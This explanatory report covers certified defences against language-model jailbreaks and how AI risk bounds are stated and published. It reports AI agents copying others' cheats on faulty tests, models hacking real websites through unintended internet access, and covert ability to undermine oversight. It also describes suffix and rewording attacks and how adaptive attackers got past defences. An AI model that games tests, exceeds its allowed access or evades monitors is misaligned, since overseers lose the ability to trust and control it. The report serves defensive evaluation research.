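Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though the record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected it. That rate would already exceed a 30% limit. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

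These rates may not carry over to other systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

A company that uses several agents should therefore measure how often they fail together when connected as they will be in use. It can also limit how much of each other's work the agents see, or have honest agents post warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

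## Certificates against attackers and the assumptions that failed

The claim about the chatbot doesn't cover users who try to make it fail. To cover them, the company needs a bound on the worst case, which no sample of ordinary traffic can provide. A certificate can provide that bound for a defined kind of attack. It is a proof that no attack of that kind changes the outcome, or that such attacks succeed with at most a stated probability. Researchers first developed certificates for image classifiers, and some of the assumptions behind them proved false.

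### Image classifiers

An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a limit on what such changes can do to a classifier that votes. The classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, labels them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label's expected share of the vote is at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

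*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

The proof works because changing the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The new cloud mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes can switch. In the worst case, a change of size *r* lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*) by *r*/σ, so the label keeps its majority as long as *r* is below *R*. With σ at 0.5, a vote share of 99% gives a radius of 1.16, and 90% gives 0.64. In practice, *p* is a Clopper–Pearson lower bound calculated from the votes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test images against changes of size up to 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

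The theorem holds for any classifier, but it protects users only if dangerous changes are small by this measure. Brightening every pixel of a typical 224 × 224 colour image by 0.01 is a change of about 3.9, yet it is hard to see. *Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) presents natural-looking images that certified classifiers mislabelled while issuing certificates for the wrong labels. The theorem still holds for these images, because it guarantees only that nearby images get the same label, which may be wrong.

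The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that broke a verification program's guarantees. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found input changes within the certified radius that altered the label.

Researchers have largely fixed the problem of rounding errors. Jin and colleagues proposed calculating with intervals wide enough to contain the errors. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gave a version of the voting method that stays valid on real computers and certifies nearly the same radii. The problem of measuring change is only partly solved. Certificates now exist for rotated images and for images with a patch pasted over them, but each covers only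 its own kind of change. Within those limits, certificates have become stronger. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised the ImageNet figure from 49% to 71% for changes of the same size.

Measurement is also a problem for text. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out that attackers of a language model don't need to hide their changes, and that the text they add can be longer than the original request.

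### SmoothLLM's vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the voting method to prompts. Suppose a prompt has *m* characters, and the last *m*ₛ are a suffix that an attacker added to get a harmful answer. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt and replaces *M* randomly chosen characters in each with random ones. The model responds to every copy, and a judge labels each response harmful or safe. If more than half are labeled harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one labeled safe.

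Let α be the chance that an altered copy gets a safe response. The copies are independent, so the defence works with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summing from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

To use this formula, Robey and colleagues need a value for α. Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote share from noisy copies of the image in question. Robey and colleagues instead assume that the attack is *k-unstable*, meaning that it always fails once *k* or more characters of the suffix have changed, and always works if fewer have. Then α is the chance that at least *k* of the *M* replacements fall in the suffix:

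α = Σ C(*m*ₛ, *i*) C(*m* − *m*ₛ, *M* − *i*) / C(*m*, *M*), summing from *i* = *k* to the smaller of *M* and *m*ₛ

This leaves out the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character, which Robey and colleagues include.

For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, suppose SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each of ten copies. On average, ten of those changes fall in the suffix. If the attack fails whenever at least *k* = 8 suffix characters change, the probability α that it fails on a given copy is 0.863, and the defence works with a probability of about 0.999. The majority vote accounts for the increase, because an attack that gets through one copy 14% of the time has to get through at least six of the ten.

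The published formula for α mistakenly has C(*M*, *i*) instead of C(*m*ₛ, *i*). With the printed formula, the probabilities for all values of *i* in this example add up to about 0.00006 instead of 1. The mistake probably didn't affect the paper's plots, which show high probabilities that the printed formula could not produce.

Even the correct formula depends on the suffix's length and the value of *k*, neither of which the operator knows when a prompt arrives. If the suffix were 50 characters long and *k* were still 8, α would fall to 0.096 and the certified probability to about 0.1%. Shorter suffixes may be more fragile, but the operator would need evidence of that.

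The defence also makes ordinary answers worse. When Robey and colleagues changed 5% of characters and used 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 64.3%. They describe a variant that largely avoids this loss by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote is safe. The certificate doesn't cover that variant, because the model then responds to the attacker's exact text.

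### Letting the assumption fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a fixed number of changes. They started from 500 harmful requests, used two published attack methods on two small open models, and measured how often the attacks succeeded as more characters of the suffix changed. The success rate fell gradually and then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, with randomly placed replacements, they fitted the curve

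success rate after *k* changes ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

This gives about 30% with no changes, 2.8% after eight changes, and never less than 1.3%. When the changes fell in one continuous block, the curve levelled off at about 4.3%.

The gradual fall alone doesn't refute the assumption, because each attack could fail abruptly at its own *k* while the average declined smoothly. The remaining 1.3% is stronger evidence against it, since it suggests that some attacks survive however many characters change. But part of that 1.3% may come from the judge. Robey and colleagues found that the model often responded to a heavily altered prompt by pointing out unrelated words, and that some judges count this response as a successful attack.

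Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace "always fails" with "works with probability at most ε". For a prompt with at least *k* changes in the suffix, the chance of a safe response is then at least 1 − ε. They make no assumption about prompts with fewer changes, so in the worst case the attack works on all of them. The new lower bound on α is the old value multiplied by 1 − ε. For the same prompt and ten copies, with *k* at 8, the results are:

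| ε | Lower bound on α | Certified probability that the defence works | Attacks that could succeed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.820 | 0.996 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.604 | 0.840 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.447 | 553 |

A small violation does little harm because the vote absorbs it. The certified probability stays above 95% until ε reaches about 0.19, the breakdown point for a 95% claim.

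More copies help only if α is above one half, which here means an ε below about 0.42. At an ε of 0.3, going from ten copies to 100 raises the certified probability from 0.84 to about 0.99. At an ε of 0.5, the same increase lowers it from 0.45 to about 0.10, because a larger vote more reliably returns the majority's answer, and the majority may now be harmful.

The original assumption is mainly too optimistic, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it "overly conservative". If ε is 0.3, a company that assumes it is zero will claim that the defence works 99.9% of the time, when the evidence supports only 84%. The original certificate is cautious in one respect, since it assumes that an attack always works when fewer than *k* characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also offer a tighter bound that uses the fitted curve for those cases. For this example, with ε at 0.05, the tighter bound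 raises α from 0.820 to about 0.95, but it is valid only if the curve describes the attack in question.

### What the value of ε depends on

Kumarappan and Mehrotra illustrate the use of the new certificate with a hypothetical organisation that accepts an ε of 0.05. On the fitted curve, the success rate falls below 5% after six changes, so the organisation sets *k* to 6. No value of *k* would satisfy an ε of 0.01, because the curve never falls below 1.3%.

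The curve is an average over many attacks, but the certificate needs ε to hold for each one. Suppose 5% of attacks survive any number of changes and the other 95% are strictly *k*-unstable. The average is 0.05, and using it as ε for *k* = 8 gives a certified limit of 0.4% on the chance of success. About 5% of attacks could succeed, nearly 14 times that limit. An attacker who found one of the surviving prompts could also reuse it repeatedly. A tester can look for such prompts by altering each attack many times and reporting the highest success rates as well as the average.

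An estimate of ε also applies only to the kinds of attack it was measured on. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that an attack which rewords the whole request was harder to disrupt than one that adds a suffix. In Robey and colleagues' tests on the Vicuna model, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of a suffix attack from 58% to 1%, but cut that of a rewording attack only from 82% to 47% on the same set of requests. A company that estimated ε from suffix attacks alone would badly overestimate its protection against rewording.

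People can also design new attacks once they know about a defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adjust their suffix in response to the altered copies. Robey and colleagues tried attacks adapted to SmoothLLM and found them no stronger than ordinary ones, but this doesn't rule out stronger ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero.

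A limit on how much prompts can change is much harder to justify for attackers than for ordinary users, because attackers have a reason to look for whatever the test left out. A company that publishes this certificate should therefore name the attacks it used to estimate ε, and estimate ε again when a new kind of attack appears.

### Erase-and-Check

Kumar and colleagues' method, Erase-and-Check, does not use ε. It needs only a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

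Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request that the filter recognises and adds at most *d* tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original request, so the filter flags it and the system rejects the prompt. That is the whole proof. For a filter whose labels are partly random, the theorem becomes

P(Erase-and-Check flags the request plus the suffix) ≥ P(the filter flags the request alone)

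for every suffix of at most *d* tokens. The suffix can be one that nobody has invented yet, and it doesn't matter how fragile it is.

The company can therefore get a bound on attacks by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests held out from its training. By the rule of three, this result supports a detection rate of at least 97.5%, if future harmful requests come from the same population. Without the erasing, when the small filter read only the full prompt, attacks that added 12 tokens cut its detection rate to zero.

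Each shortened version adds another chance of a false alarm, but this was a minor problem for suffixes. With up to 30 tokens erased, the system still accepted at least 97% of safe prompts with either filter. This figure comes only from testing, because the theorem gives no guarantee for safe prompts.

#### Weaker assumptions about where the text is

Kumar and colleagues also prove versions that don't require the added text to be at the end. If the added text can be a block anywhere in the prompt, the filter has to check every block of up to *d* tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered, the filter has to check every combination. A 100-token prompt has about 5 × 10²⁰ combinations of 20 tokens. Even with the small filter, allowing for two scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, and six took 28 seconds.

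Weaker assumptions made the bound on the chatbot's failure rate wider. Here they leave the guaranteed detection rate unchanged, but the check takes more computing time and may cause more false alarms. A faster version of the suffix check, which examines a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of attacks in tests. But it has no certificate, because it may skip the one shortened prompt that matches the original request.

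All versions assume that deleting a limited number of tokens leaves a request that the filter recognises. An attacker who rewrites the request, or spreads its meaning through a long story, may leave no such request, and then the theorem is still true but doesn't apply.

### An audit with predictions fixed in advance

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six defences, including SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, on attacks written in ordinary language. Before inspecting the results, they wrote down what they would expect to see if each defence's assumption failed. Attacks would succeed at least as often against SmoothLLM as against no defence, and their success rate against Erase-and-Check would be the same however much of the prompt it erased.

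They collected 100 attack prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open-weight models. The full audit has 13,800 records, of which 600 concern SmoothLLM and 1,800 concern Erase-and-Check. The percentages of successful attacks were:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 |
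| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 |

Erase-and-Check's mean was 13.16% whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Both predictions so held on average, and Pratap and colleagues conclude that the assumptions fail for this kind of attack.

#### How much the audit shows

Four of the six models refused all of these prompts without a defence. A defence can't lower a success rate of zero, so only Phi-4 and Granite could show any benefit. On those two models, Erase-and-Check cut the number of successful attacks from 80 to 63 out of 200. The overall mean hardly changed because 16 attacks succeeded on the other models, where none had succeeded without the defence. A filter that only rejects prompts can't cause an attack to succeed, so those 16 must have another cause, such as random variation in the responses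 or a difference in the set-up.

SmoothLLM's rise from 13.33% to 15.17% is only 11 more successes in 600 conversations, which could easily be chance. The increase on Phi-4, from 24 to 38, is statistically significant on its own (*p* is about 0.03). But Pratap and colleagues compared 30 combinations of model and defence without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it could still be chance. Their suggestion that altered characters weaken a model's refusals is worth testing, but this result doesn't establish it.

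The audit's implementation of Erase-and-Check may be faulty. The published method rejects a prompt if the filter flags any version of it. Yet the audit lists 283 records in which every erased version was unsafe, and counts 91 of them as successful attacks that the defence missed. Unless "unsafe" means something else there, a correct implementation would have rejected all 91. The success rates are also identical at the three depths, which is surprising because language models' responses usually vary between runs. The three tests may have shared one set of responses.

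Pratap and colleagues could have settled this by also testing short suffixes. Correctly implemented defences should have worked on those and failed on the ordinary-language prompts. Without that comparison, the results could come from either a faulty implementation or a failed assumption. The audit also describes both certificates as relying on a Clopper–Pearson bound calculated from votes, which neither original paper uses.

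The attackers in the audit did not adapt to the defences, so better attackers might have done more damage. The prompts were also public, and developers may have trained the four resistant models to refuse them. Those models did much worse in a separate test with four-turn conversations, where between 5% and 76% of attacks succeeded even with a monitor in place. Both certificates concern a single prompt, so neither covers multi-turn attacks.

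The audit is weak evidence about how well the two defences work. A better reason to doubt their certificates for ordinary-language attacks is that the theorems require a fragile or removable suffix, which such prompts don't have. Robey and colleagues' own results for the rewording attack also support this doubt.

### A theorem that is false

Erase-and-Check's theorem covers only added text that the filter can remove, so an ordinary-language attack that gets past the filter doesn't refute it. If a theorem is false, however, the guarantee can fail even for attacks that meet every stated condition. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example.

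Their method also takes a vote, but each copy hides a random selection of the prompt's tokens from the model. Let ρ be the chance that a copy shows none of the tokens an attacker changed. The attacker can influence only the remaining share of copies, 1 − ρ. In the worst case, all of those switch from the winning label to the other one, so the winner loses 1 − ρ of the vote and its rival gains the same amount. For the winner to stay ahead, its original lead must satisfy

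lead > 2 − 2ρ

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem states it as lead > 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet.

An example shows that the printed version is false. Suppose each copy shows half of the tokens and the attacker changes one token, so ρ is 0.5. The printed condition then requires only a lead above zero, which a vote of 60% to 40% satisfies. But the changed token appears in half of the copies. If all of those copies voted for the winner before the change and switch after it, the result becomes 10% to 90%.

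The correction removes much of what the paper claims to certify. In the main setting, each copy shows 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token. The required lead is then 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1, so the theorem certifies nothing in this setting. The paper reports certifying an average of about 15 changed tokens. If copies show only 10% of the tokens, the corrected condition can certify at most six changes, whereas the paper reports a median of 28. The model also scores only 34% on a general knowledge test when copies show 10% of the tokens, compared with 68% when they show 90%.

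The defence itself may still work. Cheng and colleagues report that it cut one attack's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, and an error in the proof doesn't change that measurement. But the result covers only the attacks they tried, while a certificate is supposed to cover every attack within its stated limits.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Evidence about attackers can't fix a false theorem, so someone has to correct the mathematics and recalculate the results. If the theorem is true but its condition doesn't hold, its author can weaken the condition, as Kumarappan and Mehrotra did, or the operator can make a narrower claim. A computer proof checker would have caught the missing 1 in Cheng and colleagues' theorem, but it would have accepted SmoothLLM's corrected formula because it can't test whether real attacks are *k*-unstable.

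### Adding attackers to the chatbot's claim

Suppose the company puts Erase-and-Check in front of its chatbot, and the filter flags all 120 plain harmful requests in a random test sample. The company can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the filter will reject at least 97.5% of attacks that append at most *d* tokens to requests like those, however the attacker chooses the tokens.

The 97.5% bound covers only this kind of attack, so a bound for all attacks also depends on how common this kind is. If 80% of last month's attacks were of this kind, the system would have rejected at least 80% × 97.5%, or 78%, of all attacks that month. With no assumption about the other 20%, the share it rejected is between 78% and 100%. This is the same calculation as for new traffic.

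The 80% is much less reliable than the share of ordinary users who ask about medicines, because attackers who learn about the filter can stop using suffixes. If they all do, the guaranteed share falls to zero, even though the theorem is still true and the filter is as accurate as before. So the company should keep a row for other kinds of attack in its assumption list. Confirmed attacks that reached the chatbot without any removable text would be a sign that its assumption is failing.

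## Publishing the bounds and deciding with them

The chatbot's test supports several upper bounds on next month's failure rate, and which one a reader should use depends on the assumptions the reader accepts. If the company publishes only the lowest, someone who doubts one assumption has no other figure to use. If it publishes only the highest, nobody can see how much the test achieved. *Layered bounds* are a list of all of them, in which each bound rests on one assumption fewer than the bound before it:

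| Assumption dropped at this step | Range for next month's failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| Unscored responses fail as often as scored ones | 0.20% to 2.20% |
| The judge misses nothing (it now catches at least 80%) | 0.20% to 2.25% |
| New kinds of prompt, up to 5% of traffic, fail as often as the rest | 0.19% to 7.1% |
| The chatbot behaves with users as it did in the test | 0% to 100% |

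The first four rows also require that the sampled prompts were drawn at random, that the chatbot fails on familiar kinds of prompt as often as it did last month, and that nobody is trying to make it fail.

In the fourth row, new traffic raises the upper bound above the operator's limit of 5%. The company should therefore print the breakdown point beside that bound, stating that the overall failure rate stays within 5% unless new traffic fails at more than about 25 times the 2.25% limit for tested traffic.

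### Dividing the allowance for error

None of these figures includes sampling error. For a claim with 95% confidence, the company can accept at most a 5% chance that bad luck in sampling makes its bound too low. The claim uses estimates from two samples. The sample of last month's traffic gives the shares of responses that were unscored or confirmed unsafe, and a set of known unsafe responses gives the judge detection rate. If each estimate has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 5%, however the errors are related.

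With that split, last month's upper bound rises from 2.25% to about 2.6%. To claim a detection rate of at least 0.80, the company needs a judge that catches all of 17 known unsafe responses, compared with all of 14 if the whole 5% were allotted to the judge. Next month's upper bound becomes about 7.4%, and the breakdown point falls from 25 to about 20.

The company doesn't have to split the 5% equally. Known unsafe responses are scarce and logged prompts are plentiful, so it could allow 1% for the traffic sample and 4% for the judge. It would then need only 15 known unsafe responses, and next month's bound would rise by less than a tenth of a point. It has to fix the split before seeing the results, because picking the most favorable split afterwards could push the chance of error above 5%.

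The 5% limit on new traffic is an assumption, so it gets no share of the allowance. If it is false, the failure rate can exceed 7.4% however lucky the sampling was.

### A good statement and a bad one

The company could publish this:

> With 95% confidence, at most 7.4% of the responses that version 3 of our chatbot gives next month will break our written medical guidelines. We tested 10,000 random prompts from last month's logs, made no assumption about the 200 responses that our judge failed to score, and allowed for the judge missing one unsafe response in five. The figure holds if at most 5% of next month's prompts are of a new kind, familiar kinds fail as often as last month, the chatbot behaves with users as it did in the test, and nobody is trying to make it fail. Under the same conditions, the rate will be at most 5% unless the failure rate for new kinds of prompt is more than about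 20 times our upper limit for familiar kinds. We have not tested prompts from the country where we are about to launch. We will withdraw this statement if new kinds of prompt exceed 5% of traffic or if we change the model, its system prompt or its output filter.

It could also publish this:

> In rigorous testing on 10,000 real prompts, our chatbot proved 99.8% safe.

The second statement is easy to defend, since people confirmed only 20 of the 9,800 scored responses as unsafe. But a reader would assume that the 99.8% covers all 10,000 prompts, so they wouldn't suspect that the 200 missing labels could add two percentage points to the failure rate. The statement also uses "safe" in place of written guidelines that reviewers could apply, and "proved" makes a result about last month sound like a property of the chatbot.

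The bad statement also contains no prediction, so it would still be a correct account of the test if 10% of next month's responses broke the guidelines. Under the model statement, that result would mean either that one of the conditions had failed or that the company had been unlucky in its sampling, and people could find out which.

### What developers published in 2026

Developers of the most capable models make claims about much worse outcomes than bad medical advice, and they mostly state them in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed. Another is that, if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

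According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report of that name, Anthropic treats each kind of risk as the product of three factors: the probability of the misalignment, the harm to expect from it, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Readers can't calculate this product if the factors are given only in words. For example, a report might call misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. If those phrases mean 1% and 60%, safeguards fail to prevent 40% of the harm, and the first and third factors multiply to 0.4%. If they mean 5% and 55%, the product is 2.25%, nearly six times as much.

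Anthropic does adjust its ratings for uncertainty. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". By Mowshowitz's account, the eight claims would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. That is the verbal equivalent of widening a bound, but a reader can't tell how much each assumption contributed.

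#### Stated and tested

Anthropic states its main assumptions openly. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims fail if this one is false, so a layered version of the argument would include a row for the risk without assuming the first claim.

Anthropic has tested that claim with evaluations in which its models were poor at hiding their reasoning and their actions. Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation, so the evidence is weakest for the most dangerous models. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic learned of this only through a later review of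 records. An assumption list should include evidence of this kind, although one such episode can't establish a detection rate.

The claim that Anthropic has thought of enough threats is harder to test. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Mowshowitz argues that handling those eight is little evidence that it can handle unlisted ones, because Anthropic designed its defences with the list in mind. Similarly, a company that fixes its chatbot's failures on a set of test prompts learns little about how it handles other prompts by rerunning the same set.

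METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the assessment in Anthropic's previous report, from February, of the risk of AI automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on evidence that had appeared since. One fault was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey, which is a small version of the missing-label problem.

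#### Redacted

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but noted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

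METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording gave readers no reason to suspect this, although a range would have.

METR, for example, estimated that scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Both ranges include two, so these scores alone can't show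 whether the rate had doubled.

Readers can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

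Redactions were much less of a problem in other reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies, says that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it discloses. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had little chance to find evidence that the report left out.

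#### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI has described how it intends to argue for safety but has not yet published such an argument for a particular training run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) holds that developers should be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

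Several of the guidelines would improve an assumption list. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a second team member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If a new problem undermines the safety case, a plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect. This plan serves the same purpose as the last sentence of the chatbot's model statement.

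The guidelines also call for monitoring with high recall, meaning a high detection rate. An outsider could check a claim of "at least 80%, measured on 17 known cases", but couldn't check a claim of "high" recall. The public disclosures that 卜 describes are findings from investigations into serious incidents, so they come too late to help anyone judge a run beforehand.

### Open evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that most company claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, therefore wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

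Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods in enough detail to test whether they work, which is hard to arrange privately among competitors. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less from faster progress than company employees, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

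Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic with most of the best evidence redacted. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. But the need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold evidence than to withhold a range. METR published "1.1 to 2.9" without revealing the trade secrets behind it, and the chatbot company could publish its counts and assumptions while keeping its users' prompts private.

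Even with full disclosure, there is no agreed way to turn the evidence into a number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists open questions about how to structure a risk model, what to include, how to combine different kinds of evidence, how to validate the result and who should maintain it. The company can easily validate its bound for the chatbot by comparing it with a sample of next month's responses, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate to compare with. The paper also recommends independent evaluation and tiered disclosure, which could let auditors see more than the public does.

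### Deciding with a range

Suppose the operator values a release at 1 − 20θ, where θ is now next month's failure rate, and values holding the chatbot back at 0. Release is worth 1 if the chatbot never fails and 0 if it fails 5% of the time, which is why the operator's limit is 5%. With θ between 0.19% and 7.1%, the value of release is between 0.96 and −0.43, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to release the chatbot.

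The worst-case rule, which economists call *maximin*, picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome of releasing the chatbot is −0.43, and holding it back always gives 0, so the rule picks holding it back.

An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice for the true value of θ. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the operator releases the chatbot and θ is 7.1%, its regret is 0.43. If it holds back and θ is 0.19%, its regret is 0.96. Full release therefore has the smaller maximum regret.

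The operator may also be able to release the chatbot to a random share *s* of users. The largest regret is then 0.96 × (1 − *s*) at the low end of the range and 0.43 × *s* at the high end. The best share makes the two equal:

*s* = 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.43) ≈ 69%

| Share of users | Value if θ is 0.19% | Value if θ is 7.1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 69% | 0.67 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
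| 100% | 0.96 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

Manski favours this rule and compares such a split to an investor's diversified portfolio. A split guarantees some mistakes, but it prevents the large mistake that could result from treating everyone the same way.

The two rules differ because the worst-case rule ignores missed benefits. If the upper end of the range were 5.1%, release could lose at most 0.02 and might gain 0.96. The operator would still hold the chatbot back under the worst-case rule, but would release it to 98% of users under minimax regret. The most familiar rule in economics, maximising expected value, needs a probability for each value of θ. If the operator thought all values in the range equally likely, θ would average 3.7% and it would release the chatbot to everyone, but that is a strong assumption about something the company hasn't tested.

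Minimax regret also depends on how much the operator dislikes failures. If the 20 in the formula were replaced by a number above about 27, the rule would rank no release above full release. At 40, the best partial release would be to 33% of users.

The 69% also comes from treating the decision as final. At ten million responses a year, 69% of users receive about 577,000 a month, and at the top of the range about 41,000 of those would be unsafe. An operator that can decide again next month would do better to start with a pilot for 1% of users, which would narrow the range while causing a small fraction of the harm.

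### When harm is irreversible

The calculation works because releasing the chatbot to 69% of users causes about 69% of the harm, and because the operator can stop if things go badly. Neither is true if a disaster takes only one person who obtains a working recipe for a biological weapon, or one model that escapes its developer's control.

Suppose that any release, however small, could cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000 on the operator's scale, and that the company can say only that its probability is between zero and 1%. At 1%, the expected loss is 10. Full release gains 1, so its largest regret is 9, compared with 1 for holding back. Releasing to 69% of users has a largest regret of 9.3, worse than full release because it gives up some of the benefit without reducing the danger. Minimax regret now favours holding back, as the worst-case rule does, and would favour release only if the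 company could bound the probability below 0.2%.

That threshold depends on the assumed cost. If the disaster cost a million instead of 1,000, the probability would have to be below 0.0002%, which no realistic number of tests could show. In such cases the cost estimate largely settles the decision, so people should argue about it openly. Holding back also lets the company release later with better evidence, a benefit this calculation omits.

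### Complaints about wide bounds

Many researchers share William Cochran's complaint that worst-case ranges are too wide to be useful. Manski writes that some are comfortable with bounds, while many insist on single figures even when these have fragile foundations.

Cochran's complaint is right only about the last row of the chatbot's table. Nobody can act on "between 0% and 100%", so the company has to defend the assumption that the chatbot behaves with users as it did in the test. But an operator with a 10% limit can already release the chatbot on the 7.1% bound from another row, without settling whether the new country resembles the old ones. An operator with a 5% limit can see from the width that it needs evidence from the new country, whereas a single figure of 0.20% would have led it to release the chatbot without any.

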